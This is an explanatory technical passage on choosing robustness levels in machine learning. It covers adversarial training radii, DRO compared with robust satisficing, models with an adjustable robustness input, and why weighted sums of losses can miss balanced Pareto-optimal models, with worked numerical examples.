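If a sensor drifts by up to 2%, that bound can serve as the training radius ε. Training at a larger radius for safety can reduce standard accuracy more than it improves robustness. In a comparison of adversarial training methods, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that one network's standard accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6% when the training radius rose to 10/255 partway through, while its accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

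A tolerated failure rate gives a value for ρ, but training at that value may not give the best results at it. In the experiments described earlier, networks trained at ρ = 0.01 did worse when evaluated at ρ = 0.01 than networks trained at ρ = 0.5. In certified training, the best α depends on the verifier, so it has to be chosen by validation.

The designer can also specify how much ordinary performance to give up. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, search for the most robust model that keeps the loss of accuracy within a set limit. For example, a designer who required at least 83% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 would choose β = 3 from the four weights tested in the TRADES results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts such a limit into the training problem itself, minimising the worst-case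 loss subject to a maximum ordinary loss.

### Known size or known direction

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare two ways of using partial knowledge about a shift. In Wasserstein DRO, the radius r states how large a shift the model should withstand. If the true shift has size D, their bound on the extra loss after the shift contains

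L · max(D − r, 0) + penalty(r)

where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data move. Increasing r lowers the first term until r = D, after which only the penalty can grow. The penalty never grows faster than L per unit of r, so r = D minimises the bound.

*Robust satisficing* instead starts with a maximum acceptable loss on the training data. Among models within that limit, it selects the one whose worst-case loss rises most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training distribution.

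In an example from the paper, the loss is |1 − xz|, the designer chooses x between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training selects x = 1. So does DRO at any radius r below 1, because its worst-case loss, 1 − x + rx, falls as x increases. Satisficing with a tolerance of 0.2 selects x = 0.8.

| Method | Loss at z = 1 | Loss at z = 1.5 | Loss at z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO, r = 0.5 | **0** | 0.5 | **0.5** |
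| Satisficing, tolerance 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** | 0.6 |

DRO has the lower worst loss if z may move by 0.5 in either direction, but satisficing does better if z can only rise. This fits the paper's general finding that DRO is better when the size of a shift is known but its direction is not, while satisficing can be better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. The example also shows that a correct radius doesn't guarantee a change in the model.

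*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius using validation data. At each candidate radius, it solves the DRO problem and counts the validation batches whose average loss is no higher than the predicted worst case. It selects a radius at which at least 90% of batches meet that condition. If the validation data come from the training distribution, the selected radius protects against sampling error but gives no assurance about a later distribution shift.

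### One model for every setting

The people who train a model may not know how cautious its users want to be. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, therefore train a model h(x, λ) that takes the robustness level λ as a second input. Setting λ to 0 gives the average risk over several data sources, and setting it to 1 gives the risk on the worst source. Values in between give CVaR with a tail of size 1 − λ. A doctor using the model could then choose λ without retraining it.

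A simple training method draws λ at random and minimises the matching CVaR. If the model is flexible enough, any distribution of λ that covers the whole range gives the best model at every level. A real network has to share its parameters between levels, so the distribution matters. Singh and colleagues recalculate the distribution at each step, choosing the mixture of levels whose average gradient is smallest. With a suitable step size, a descent step using this gradient improves the model at some levels without making it worse at any.

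They measure *maximum regret*, the largest gap at any λ between the model's risk and that of a model trained for that λ alone. On predictions of bicycle rentals, maximum regret was 0.42 for their method, 0.72 for training with uniformly drawn λ, 0.66 for a model trained only for the worst case, and 4.81 for one trained only for the average.

Another test of the method used coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicts the label in most of the training data, but the link weakens or reverses elsewhere.

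| Training | Usual colour link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **96.1%** | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | **75.5%** |
| Adjustable, uniform λ | 96.0% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Adjustable, Singh and colleagues | 95.8% | **69.5%** | 70.3% |

The adjustable model does well in all three columns, but only if the user sets λ near 0 for the first and near 1 for the other two. The fixed models are not adjusted for each column. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to state their preferred level and that their method needs more computation.

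The same idea works for adversarial training. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) minimises (1 − λ) times the clean loss plus λ times the attacked loss, drawing a new λ for each example. Small added networks use λ to rescale and shift the main network's internal features. At first, the adjustable model was much less accurate than models trained for a single λ, because it used the same normalisation for every λ even though the features at λ = 0 had very different means and variances from the others. With separate normalisation for λ = 0, it performed about as well as those models, and sometimes better.

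*A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) argues that the added networks increase size, training time and delay. It instead adds adjustable noise to the weights. It trains only at λ = 0 and λ = 1, then scales the noise for levels in between. This takes less computation, but training does not directly optimise those intermediate levels.

### Models that no weighted sum selects

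Varying the weight between two losses may not reveal every useful compromise. Suppose training can reach three models:

| Model | Standard error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 60% |
| B | 14% | 50% |
| C | 18% | 40% |

With weight w on the worst-case error, the weighted sums for A, B and C are 6 + 54w, 14 + 36w and 18 + 22w percentage points. A has the lowest sum when w is below 0.375 and C when w is above it, so no weight selects B, even though B is the best choice for a designer who can accept a standard error of at most 15%. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that weighted sums can find only the convex part of a trade-off curve, and B lies on a non-convex part between A and C.

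When the losses and the set of models are convex, the trade-off curve has no such dents, and *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that varying the weights should then be enough to reach all of it. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Hu, Xian and colleagues prove that even for linear networks, weighted sums generally miss part of the curve if several tasks share a layer too narrow to fit them all. The missed solutions tend to be the balanced ones. If the layer is wide enough, one model is best at every task, and any positive weights find it.

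To fix this, Hu and colleagues propose choosing between models at random. In the example, using A for a random third of inputs and C for the rest gives a standard error of 14% and a worst-case error of at most 46.7%, which is better than B. But the designer has to keep two models, and the same input can receive different answers on different occasions.
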